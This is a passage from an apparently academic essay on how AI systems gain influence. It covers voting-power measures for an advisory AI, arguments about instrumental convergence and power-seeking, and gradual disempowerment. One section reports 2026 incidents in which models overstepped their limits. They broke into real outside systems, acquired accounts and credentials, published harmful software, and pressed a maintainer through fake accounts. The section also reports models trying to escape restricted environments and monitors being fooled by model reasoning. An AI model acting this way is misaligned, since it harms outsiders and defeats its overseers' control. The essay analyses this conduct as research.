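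The example shows that a measure should account for the order in which people act, which Braham and Holler could accept, since the order is part of the rules. The first legislator's advantage is that she gets the rise without damaging her reputation. The example does not show that she has more influence over whether it passes. It also makes sense to care about actions that the present occupant of a position would never take, because occupants change. A scoring system that has never rejected a famous laboratory might start to do so after an update, and the foundation would want to know beforehand how much damage that could do.

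Napel and Widgrén's own approach is to compare the actual outcome with a "shadow outcome", which is what would have happened if the actor had behaved differently. The Penrose-Banzhaf measure makes this comparison with random votes, but other versions can include positions that carry no vote, such as a proposer's. Napel and Widgrén calculate the influence of a proposer who makes five voters a single take-it-or-leave-it offer between 0 and 1, which four of them must accept. If they refuse, the outcome stays at 0. When the favourite points of all six are drawn at random, a small shift in the proposer's favourite point moves the outcome by 0.625 of that shift on average, while the same shift in a voter's favourite point moves it by 0.15. The proposer therefore has more than four times a voter's influence, although a calculation based only on votes would leave the proposer out.

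### An AI system that only advises

An AI that only advises is a harder test for both sides. Suppose it recommends approval or rejection, and a simple majority of the three members decides. Its recommendation does not count as a vote, so the AI is never critical and scores 0. Each member is critical when the other two split, and scores 1/2.

Braham and Holler could include the AI's recommendation in the game form, as a move that the members see before they vote. Each member then has four possible plans: always approve, always reject, follow the recommendation, or do the opposite. If all four are equally likely for each member, changing the recommendation changes the decision half the time. But in half of those cases, a recommendation to approve causes the rejection. The calculation would give the same result for anything else the members could see, such as the colour of the application folder,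 because it contains no information about what the members pay attention to.

Now suppose each member independently follows the recommendation with probability 0.8 and otherwise votes by tossing a coin. After a recommendation to approve, a member votes yes with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The application succeeds if all three vote yes, with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, or if exactly two do, with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, for a total of 0.972. After a recommendation to reject, a member votes yes with probability 0.1. All three vote yes with probability 0.1³ = 0.001 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, for a total of 0.028. Changing the recommendation from reject to approve therefore raises the probability of approval by 0.972 − 0.028 = 0.944.

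This is the same subtraction that Dahl used, and it requires no information about what the AI wants. The members' influence, meanwhile, has shrunk. Ruth's vote matters only if her two colleagues split, and the probability of that falls from 0.5 to 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 once they have seen the recommendation.

The AI's influence over the committee (0.944) is greater than its influence over any one member (0.8), because a member who votes against the recommendation is usually outvoted by the other two. With five such members, its influence over the committee would be about 0.983. A foundation that enlarged its committee to dilute the AI's influence would increase it instead, as long as the new members deferred as much as the old ones and did so independently. If the original three either all followed the recommendation or all tossed coins, the AI's influence over the committee would be only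 0.8.

The same assumption about the members can be applied to the foundation's other rules.

| Rule | AI's Penrose-Banzhaf score | Effect of the AI's verdict when members defer with probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The AI must pass the application | 0.5 | 0.972 |
| A unanimous committee can override a rejection | 0.375 | 0.971 |
| The AI only advises | 0 | 0.944 |

A rejected application never succeeds under the first rule. Under the second, it succeeds only if all three members vote yes despite the rejection, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. If the members did not defer at all, the effect would equal the score in every row. The three rules give the AI very different amounts of formal power, but its effect hardly differs between them when members defer this much.

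### What has to count as part of the position

Braham and Holler are right that the measure can leave out what the AI wants, since none of these calculations used it, but Napel and Widgrén are right that it must include how other people respond. A measure based only on the voting rule is close to useless for measuring an adviser's power, because it gives 0 both to a system that everyone obeys and to one that nobody reads.

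The description also has to separate deference from agreement. If the members would have reached the same verdicts on their own, changing the AI's recommendation would change nothing. The 0.8 figure has to come from cases in which the same application receives a different recommendation, which experiments on deference try to create.

It is less clear whether the members' deference is a fact about the position or about their preferences. Applying Dowding's definition requires deciding which, because it varies only other people's preferences. Lukes and Haglund report that in his view an actor's luck and decisiveness change with those preferences, while the actor's power stays the same. If Ruth follows the AI because she has ten minutes for each application and cannot check it, her deference stays fixed and the AI keeps its influence over her. If she follows it because she would rather be at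 lunch, her deference varies with her preferences, and the AI counts as having less power, although it affects applicants in the same way.

Napel and Widgrén's doubts about the line between inability and reluctance are persuasive, since most busy reviewers are probably somewhere between the two. A useful description of the AI's position would therefore include whatever makes deference likely, whether or not it works through preferences. It would cover whether members see the score before or after reading the application, how long they have, whether they must justify a disagreement, and what else they can consult.

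The formal score is still worth calculating because comparing it with the actual effect shows where a change would help. With members like Ruth and her colleagues, adding an override to the first rule reduces the effect of the AI's verdict by a thousandth. If they recorded their votes before seeing the verdict, its effect would fall from 0.972 to 0.5, and the adviser's influence would fall from 0.944 to zero.

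## The case that AI will gain influence by seeking power

The foundation's AI adviser could change most of the committee's decisions without wanting anything. The best-known argument that AI will become powerful concerns a different kind of system, one that has goals and plans how to achieve them. According to the argument, such a system will seek power even if it doesn't value power for its own sake, because power helps with almost any goal.

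Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some means are useful for a wide range of final goals, meaning goals an agent values for their own sake. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) names Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) as the thesis's most prominent advocates. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody has told it to stay switched on.

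Bostrom's standard example is an AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible. It has reason to keep itself running, to acquire money and materials, and to improve its own thinking. It also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped caring about them. An AI that wanted postage stamps instead would have nearly all the same reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such, but later writers grouped these aims together as power-seeking, because each one makes the agent better able to achieve its goal. Hobbes had explained people's pursuit of power in a similar way.

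Bostrom also defended the orthogonality thesis, which holds roughly that a system's intelligence does not determine its final goals. If he is right, making an AI more intelligent will not by itself make it care about people or dislike power.

### From capable agents to disempowerment

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned these ideas into an argument with six premises about what will happen by 2070:

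1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from having power over people.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that sometimes would but still look attractive to use.
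4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage, say more than a trillion dollars' worth.
5. This will grow until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each premise assuming the earlier ones were true. His overall estimate was about 5 per cent in April 2021, and he raised it to more than 10 per cent a year later. Because the probabilities are multiplied together, someone can find every premise plausible and still think the conclusion unlikely. For example, a probability of two-thirds for each premise gives an overall probability of about 9 per cent.

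The third and fourth premises depend on what Carlsmith calls misaligned behaviour, meaning unintended behaviour caused by a problem with a system's objectives. An AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price is merely incompetent. An AI that runs an electricity grid is misaligned if a fault in its objectives leads it to supply one town and cut off another during certain storms. It is not seeking power by doing this, but it would be if it broke into other computers to work out how to supply the favoured town better, or if it resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it.

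Carlsmith thinks this difference matters because it affects how people can recover from accidents. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it is not trying to spread. A system that sought power would work against the people trying to stop it, perhaps more skillfully than they do.

Carlsmith sets aside systems that want power for its own sake, though he allows that training might produce them if gaining power correlated with good performance. He suggests that "options-seeking" might be a less misleading term than "power-seeking". In one of his examples, OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide and seek in a simulated room with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight. They learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them to climb in, although the ramps were of no direct use to the hiders. Carlsmith notes that it is unclear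 how much planning the players did, but the example shows that training can produce a habit of taking control of useful objects without directly rewarding it.

The argument does not apply to the classifiers in Barcelona, which make no plans. It also does not cover gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence by handing their tasks to AI.

### Power as average achievable value

Carlsmith says that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition". In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and prove theorems about it. They measure an agent's power by how well it could do from a given position, averaged over many goals it might have.

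Suppose an agent can go left, where someone switches it off, or right, to a junction from which it can reach any one of three other outcomes. Nobody knows what the agent wants, so each of the four outcomes gets an independent, uniformly random value between 0 and 1. The switched-off state has a power of 1/2, the average value of the only outcome the agent can reach from it. The junction has a power of 3/4, the average value of the best of its three outcomes, because the probability that all three values fall below x is x³. (With n outcomes, the average value of the best one is n/(n + 1).)

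For positions from which the agent moves on through a series of states, the definition is

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the greatest total reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward shrinks with each step of delay. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent doesn't control where it starts. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step, and the formula averages the result over all the goals the agent might have.

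This power is positional because it belongs to the junction, which would score 3/4 even if the agent there wanted to be switched off or wanted nothing. Penrose's measure of voting power is similar, but it averages over how people might vote, while Turner and colleagues average over what an agent might want. Someone still has to choose the range of possible goals. As Turner and colleagues point out, if the only goal in the range is to be switched off, then the switched-off state has the most power.

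The agent's own wants matter only for the further claim that it will seek power. Four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. In 6 of them the switched-off state gets the highest value, and in the other 18 one of the outcomes beyond the junction does. So if the agent always heads for its favourite outcome, it will go to the more powerful position under three quarters of its possible goals. None of these goals is power itself, but the agent goes right because more of the outcomes it might want are there.

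Turner and colleagues prove that most goals favour one choice over another when it leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. Many environments in which an agent can be shut down have this structure. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single final screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of possibilities open. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, including goals unrelated to the game's score.

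The theorems concern agents that always make the best possible choice in a world with finitely many states, and real trained systems rarely choose that well. Turner and colleagues also give an example in which gaining power is a detour for most goals, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. But they set out partly to answer critics who thought fears of power-seeking AI came from imagining machines with human instincts, and the theorems do answer them by showing that an agent can have a reason to gain power without such instincts.

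### What power predicts when the goals are unknown

Tarsney looked for a version of the thesis with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. In his framework, an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy produces a set of probabilities for those outcomes, which he calls a lottery. An agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

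In the simplest case, one position offers every lottery that a second offers, plus some extra ones. An agent with random goals is then more likely than not to choose the first, since it may prefer one of the extra lotteries and can ignore them otherwise. If the first position's range of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, any agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will almost certainly choose the first. Survival usually fits this pattern, because an agent that stays alive can still do nothing, which would usually leave the world much as its destruction would, and can also do other things.

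The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that results of this kind are too easy to get. If "power" just means being able to pursue one's ends effectively and without sacrificing anything, then power is of course useful, but saying so is uninteresting. Tarsney replies that his results also predict what an agent will give up, since an agent that prefers the wider range will accept some risk of a bad outcome for a chance of getting it. He concedes that the condition this prediction depends on seldom holds, because most real actions open some possibilities and close others.

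He then proves that many positions cannot be ranked by power unless we know something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, which leaves the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves the others at 1/6 each. Let a good outcome be worth 1 and a bad one 0. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome, like a pensioner afraid of ruin, can expect 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome, like a gambler set on the jackpot, can expect 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. The two agents would therefore be correct to rank the positions in opposite orders.

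Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, does not have this problem, because no agent with stable preferences could do better. Near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Instrumental convergence is therefore a better guide to what future AI systems will do if they have a good chance of getting near-absolute power. It is much less useful in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and give up a quiet private life to pursue power. Much of the argument's force therefore comes from an assumption about how much power AI systems will be able to get.

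Gallow accepts that some goals are convergent and finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but he denies that this amounts to a tendency to disempower people. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026), Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close off some of an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with. He also argues that a preference for keeping options open is weaker than a preference for making them as secure as possible.

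Tarsney agrees that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that they would all go along with any topping one of them suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. But he thinks that when agents want different things and will not defer, each can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot stop it. Defenders of the argument can therefore answer Gallow that an AI has a reason to weaken people who oppose its goals, whatever it would lose by having fewer of them to deal with. The strength of this reply depends on how serious the conflict is, and judging that again requires knowing something about the AI's goals.

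### From useful to pursued

In stating the thesis, Bostrom argues that certain means would help many agents, and concludes that many agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad rejects this step. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Carlsmith's conclusion requires the stronger claim that agents will pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, whereas hardly any of the people who want money try to gain power on that scale.

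A defender can reply that people hold back because they have values an AI may lack. Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably be misaligned to some extent, but asks how badly. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that nothing outweighed it.

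Russell has described such a system, which is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so that it can run more trials. Thorstad doubts that a system able to do this would understand its instructions so crudely. He put the scenario to GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. The refusal is evidence that the model could identify what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about how a model would act in the middle of a long task.

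His objections to the theorems are more persuasive. Turner and colleagues' notion of power applies to an agent that wants to save the whales as well as to one that wants to enslave people, so we can infer little from an agent's tendency to seek power about what it will do to anyone. Their results about shutdown suggest that an AI already trying to disempower people would resist being switched off, but they give no reason to think it would try to disempower people in the first place.

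Thorstad also objects to predicting behaviour by counting outcomes. Suppose that designers replace the switched-off state at the fork with a region he calls Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland contains 100 states and the junction still leads to three outcomes, about 97 per cent of random goals would lead the agent to choose Dreamland. If this prediction is good, the danger has an easy solution. But if it is bad because any sensible agent would regard a hundred ways of counting sheep as much the same, then counting outcomes was also a poor way to predict behaviour at the original fork.

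Thorstad's final objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and rearranging those values on paper does not show that it could easily have had others. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are far more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would favour some crime. But he does not avoid crime by luck, because his upbringing did not give him values at random, and training does not give an AI values at random either.

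Tarsney says he has not argued that the goals of real systems will be anything like random, so he and Thorstad disagree less than it seems. The formal results describe what to expect from an agent nobody knows anything about, but developers know and control a good deal about the agents they train. Whether they control enough is an empirical question about actual systems.

### Models that broke into outside systems

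In 2026, AI developers and testers disclosed several cases in which models took control of things they had no permission to access. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), by the AI company Anthropic, describes four incidents involving its Claude models. In each, a model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network as a test of its hacking ability. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it broke into real systems belonging to outsiders.

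In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a service it needed, found a free alternative, opened an account and published harmful software. It then used credentials from one of the machines that installed the software to enter a company's database. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, accounts or credentials. It sought each because the next step required it, which is a small-scale example of the pattern that instrumental convergence predicts. Carlsmith's list of what power-seeking might look like in practice includes both hacking and acquiring financial resources.

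Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, coordinated with other agents or tried to evade oversight. It blamed recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way allows it to continue. Some of the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems only after it tried and failed to abort its task, which is evidence against the idea that it wanted access for its own sake.

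The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar incident in July 2026, during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. The programmer Simon Willison quotes its incident report, which counted 19 cases of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 took such action in 9 of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute knows of no real harm from the incident, but the model was trying to gain power over a person, in Dahl's sense, in order to finish an exercise.

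These cases show what the models did much more clearly than why they did it. In July, Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew this explanation in September because the explanation relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Since July, its researchers had restarted the models from various points in the original runs and changed the evidence they saw. Stronger hints that the outside systems were real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had known all along that its target was a real company and had assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

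Experiments like these are better evidence of a model's motives than its own account, because they compare what the model does under different conditions, much as Dahl's formula does. They suggest that permission mattered to Opus 4.7 and that the risk of hurting outsiders mattered little to Mythos 5. They do not establish what Mythos 5 believed or whether it wanted anything in the way a person does.

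They are also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, recreated the institute's test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in models from other companies. A model can evidently give the right moral answer and still act against it, so Thorstad's confidence that systems with good moral understanding will avoid gross harm needs more support than their answers.

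The evidence supports him on the importance of training. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. In a separate set of coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to get out of its restricted environment in 59 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in none. If a goal and the ability to plan were enough to make a model seek power, the newer models should do it about as often as Mythos 5. Training can also make such behaviour more common. In another simulation, eight of Anthropic's standard models never attacked an outside company, but a variant that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its tasks attacked one in 38 per cent of runs.

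The improvement may be smaller than these figures indicate. In the recreated incident, the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better or worse in a real system. A model's stated reasons can also mislead overseers. One of Anthropic's automated monitors flagged about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in the original incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about half when it could not.

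The incidents are strong evidence that a current model will sometimes take resources and access it has no right to when they help with its task. They support Carlsmith's later premises much less, since nothing in them resembles an attempt to build lasting power. Instrumental convergence is also a claim about many different goals, and the goals in these incidents were very similar. The exercises told the models to break into something and ran without the usual safeguards. Because access helped with the task, a model that cared only about finishing the exercise could have behaved exactly like one that also valued access for itself. A more revealing test would be to give models a range of ordinary tasks, let them come across access that none of the tasks required, and see whether they took it.

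## The case that AI gains influence from the roles it is given

In the 2026 incidents, models took access that nobody had given them. Most AI systems that affect people's lives do not need to do this, because an organisation has already given them a role in its decisions. On the positional view, such a system gains influence through what people let it do and how they respond to it, so its influence can grow even if it seeks nothing.

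### Interests, options and beliefs

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) uses the term "automatic authorities" for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what their options are. The most direct way to exercise power over people is to affect their interests, meaning whatever makes their lives go better or worse. Governments use AI to allocate housing, healthcare and visas, and courts use it to inform decisions about detention and parole. Employers use it to monitor their workers' messages, which Lazar counts as a harm in itself.

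AI systems also change people's options. Copyright software can stop someone from sharing a film, so no legal punishment is needed. Meta put a four-foot boundary around each user's avatar in its virtual world, which prevented other users from groping it. A system can add options too, as when a website shows someone an advertisement for a job they would never have found otherwise. People who do not see the advertisement are less likely to apply.

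Finally, AI systems affect what people believe and want. Search engines largely determine what many people find out about voting or vaccination, but the influence can also be much more personal. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts and showed them to a chatbot. It praised them, promised him a publishing contract worth 100,000 yuan, and told him where in his town to meet an agent. When no agent came, he printed more than five hundred pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

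A system can have a large effect on a population even if it has little effect on each person in it. Suppose 50,000 people vote in an evenly divided constituency, and the order of search results leads one voter in 200 to switch to the same candidate. That candidate gains 250 votes from the rival and wins by 500. Lazar therefore asks how many people someone has power over, as well as how much the power can do to each of them and how much of their lives it covers. A faulty model used for housing decisions can harm families in every town that uses it, not only those who would come to one prejudiced housing officer's desk.

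Lazar reserves the word "power" for agents, though he thinks some AI systems may be agents. But a system can affect people in all these ways without wanting anything. The foundation's scoring system causes some researchers to miss out on a grant. It may also discourage others from proposing unusual projects and gradually change the committee's idea of a good project.

### Structural risk

Discussions of AI's dangers once concentrated on misuse, in which someone deliberately does harm with AI, and accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, added structural risk, which arises when a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. Their historical example, which involved neither misuse nor malfunction, is the railways of Europe before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, governments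 had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped cause and widen the war.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the snow. They argue that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would do little to change the risk.

They also describe how existing pressures affect AI. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, although it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. This example is less clear-cut than the railway one, since one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake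 on might have prevented the death. But any replacement would have faced the same pressure.

A claim about structural risk is a claim about harm, and does not by itself imply that AI has power. But structural risk and a powerful position have the same test, which is whether the effect remains when the occupant is replaced.

### Institutions that need people less

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems depend on people. A government that needs soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, even if its leaders care nothing for them. That reason weakens if AI can do their work.

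Lindblom similarly argued that governments treat business carefully because they need its investment. Kulveit and colleagues in effect extend this argument to everyone who works. Workers could lose the power that comes from being needed without doing anything differently, just as the secretary in the small kingdom became less central when the ruler began to meet a minister in person.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP goes to pay for labour, a share that has hardly changed in a century. Most people have money to spend because someone needs their work. A firm that replaces its staff with AI may cut its costs, and its competitors then have to do the same or lose customers. Most people could end up unable to earn a living without anyone wanting that result. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay well off, through redistribution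 or ownership of capital, but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities.

Culture has depended on people to spread it, so a belief that ruined every community that held it would tend to die out with its believers. AI systems can now produce and spread ideas too. An early example is Sydney, a volatile and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the character became part of the training data for later models. Another company's model, Llama 3.1, would reproduce the character after a few lines of prompting. People did much of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence that culture could spread without them, but it does suggest that a cultural pattern can last partly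 because models reproduce it easily.

States have needed people to pay taxes, fight and staff offices. A rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources such as oil, depends less on its citizens and can more easily ignore them. Kulveit and colleagues think that profits from AI could have the same effect elsewhere. Soldiers and police can refuse to fire on a crowd, but this protects nobody if machines do the firing. Elections might continue while politicians turn to AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

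The rentier states are the best evidence for this argument because they show what can happen when a government needs its people less. But the results vary. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. It has also kept taxing its citizens' work, so its case doesn't show what happens when a state hardly needs its people at all.

Kulveit and colleagues warn that using one institution to correct another can make things worse. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people will have enough to live on, but they will depend on a state that no longer needs them.

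*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) recounts Bales's 2024 distinction between ways AI could disempower people. AI systems might actively exercise power over people, undermine their ability to get what they value, or play the main part in deciding humanity's future. Carlsmith's argument is mostly about AI systems that take power from people. Gradual disempowerment could bring about the other outcomes without any system trying to.

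Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, objects that handing decisions to AI could be very good if the AI served people well, since people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* similarly suggests that people could keep control of what they care about without controlling AI directly. A republican would reply that people who get what they want only because an AI system happens to be benevolent are like a slave with a kind master. This reply is strong if people cannot take the decisions back, but much weaker if they can, because handing over decisions temporarily, as a patient does to a surgeon, does not give someone a master.

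### Influence without ambition

Some recent work makes positional claims about AI systems that organisations already use. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) argue that certain systems are a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They leave open whether these systems have minds. They point out that the law came to treat corporations as actors because people were already negotiating with them and trying to hold them to account.

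By their test, something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, must treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. When a fraud-detection system flags an account and the bank freezes it, the bank is responding to the system as an actor. A market does not count, because it combines the decisions of many participants and makes none of its own.

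A traffic light seems to pass this test, though it hardly belongs in the same category as a state. Drivers organise their behaviour around it, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily avoid it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as workings that even a system's designers cannot fully interpret. These qualities make a system harder to predict or challenge, but it is unclear why they would turn a tool into an actor. The test works better for identifying important positions than for establishing what kind of thing occupies them.

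Shariff (2026) argues in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that AI agents' lack of ambition does not make them neutral. Shariff accepts that agents differ from managers, who protect their departments and do favours for allies, because an agent has no career to advance. But an agent without ambition is, in Shariff's words, "a perfect instrument" for whoever sets its objective, decides what it may do and controls the data it consults.

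Suppose a company requires its sales director to approve every discount above 10 per cent, then gives that task to an AI agent. The director used to make exceptions for old customers, and the sales staff knew whom to lobby. Now approval depends on conditions an engineer entered when installing the software. Perhaps without noticing, the engineer has gained power over the sales department that doesn't appear on the organisation chart.

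"Perfect" goes too far, since the models in the cybersecurity tests did things nobody had asked them to do. Shariff has also not yet tested the framework's central measure, which compares an organisation's official authority structure with how people exercise authority in practice. But an agent's lack of ambition can clearly make someone else more powerful. An official who thinks an order is cruel may delay it or lose the file, and replacing that official with an obedient agent removes the obstacle.

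The staff in the sales example could at least find the conditions and dispute them. Ji is more concerned with an earlier stage, when a system's design settles what the decision is about, for example by treating need as a predicted cost or merit as a score. Suppose that a hospital offers extra care to the patients who need it most, and estimates need from what each patient cost the year before. Someone who is very ill but could not take time off work to see a doctor will have cost little, and will rank low. Even doctors who choose conscientiously from the top of the list will be choosing the patients who cost the most, not necessarily those who need the most care.

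Bachrach and Baratz argued that power can keep a grievance from coming up for decision. Here the patient may not know of the grievance, and the doctors never see the case. Ji adds that people can drift into a future that a system has ranked highly while believing they chose it, like a student who enters the profession at the top of a recommended list. The complaint is not wholly new, since examinations and application forms turned merit into a score long before AI did. But an AI system can apply the same definition of merit in many more places, and a ranking that seems personal may be harder to question than a form.

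### From delegation to dependence

Suppose a city has 600 restaurants and enough inspectors to visit 200 a year. The city buys a system that ranks restaurants by how likely they are to break hygiene rules, and it tells its inspectors to start at the top of the list.

At first the city has delegated very little, since inspectors still decide whether a kitchen passes. But the ranking determines which 400 restaurants will not get a visit. Tumin and Edelmann (2025) point out in *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* that a forecast has little power when it only appears in a report. It gains power when an organisation connects it to thresholds, alerts and queues, because it then helps determine whom the organisation deals with and when.

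The inspectors then get used to the ranking. In the first few months, an inspector might visit a low-ranked restaurant on a hunch. But they keep finding dirty kitchens at the top of the list, and following hunches begins to look like a waste of time. Ji cites research finding that people who work with such systems can become complacent and rely on them too much, even when they keep the formal authority to decide. Experience will not correct this habit, because the inspectors never see the dirty kitchens at the bottom of the list.

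A few years later, an inspector retires and the city leaves her post empty. Nobody else knows which spotless dining rooms tend to have filthy kitchens. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a gradual de-skilling that could eventually extend to critical thinking and social care. According to Kulveit and colleagues, the loss can begin before AI can do the work. If people expect AI to take over inspections, fewer of them will train as inspectors, and the shortage becomes a reason to automate. Meanwhile, the city rewrites its procedures around the ranking and buys other software that relies on it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues call this infrastructural embeddedness, and it makes the system disruptive to remove.

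Restaurant owners also adapt once they learn that the ranking uses customer reviews and cleaning invoices. They answer every complaint and hire the kind of cleaning firm that the system recognises, and some may clean more thoroughly. The ranking now affects restaurants that no inspector will visit, much as the tannery affected councillors who had never heard from its owner.

Nobody in this example has to intend anything beyond using the inspectors' time sensibly. The changes may come in a different order, since restaurants could adapt within weeks, long before the inspectors lose their skills. The process can also stop. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, note that people who delegate may still keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement.

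The city could, for instance, keep 20 of its 200 visits for restaurants picked at random from the 420 it would otherwise leave out. If 5 per cent of the 420 had dirty kitchens, the random visits would find one a year on average, and none in about one year in three. Several years of these visits would show the city roughly how much the ranking missed, and would help keep its inspectors in practice.

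### Taking a role back

Whoever gives a system a role can usually take it away again, as when CRANE promised to redo its review. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, similarly argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Davidson argues that gradual disempowerment would be slow enough for people to understand it, and that they could use AI to help them respond.

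In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises Kulveit and colleagues for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. They describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with little opposition, but people often organise against a technology they think threatens them. Jedlička expects that the mere anticipation of very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict, which might slow, reverse or redirect the spread of AI.

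Defenders of the positional case can reply that taking a role back from an AI becomes harder as people come to depend on the AI. CRANE could return to human review because some people still knew how to do it. The city would first have to hire and train inspectors, and some restaurants would go uninspected in the meantime. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps. The more valuable the AI, the more people gain by getting around the limits, and a country that gives up the benefits may fall behind its rivals.

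Jedlička's criticism is a good reason to doubt that present trends naturally lead to disempowerment, since nobody knows whether dependence on AI or resistance to it will grow faster. It is a much weaker reason to think that roles carry no power while they last. A minister can dismiss a private secretary at any time, but until then the secretary decides which papers the minister receives.

### Competition

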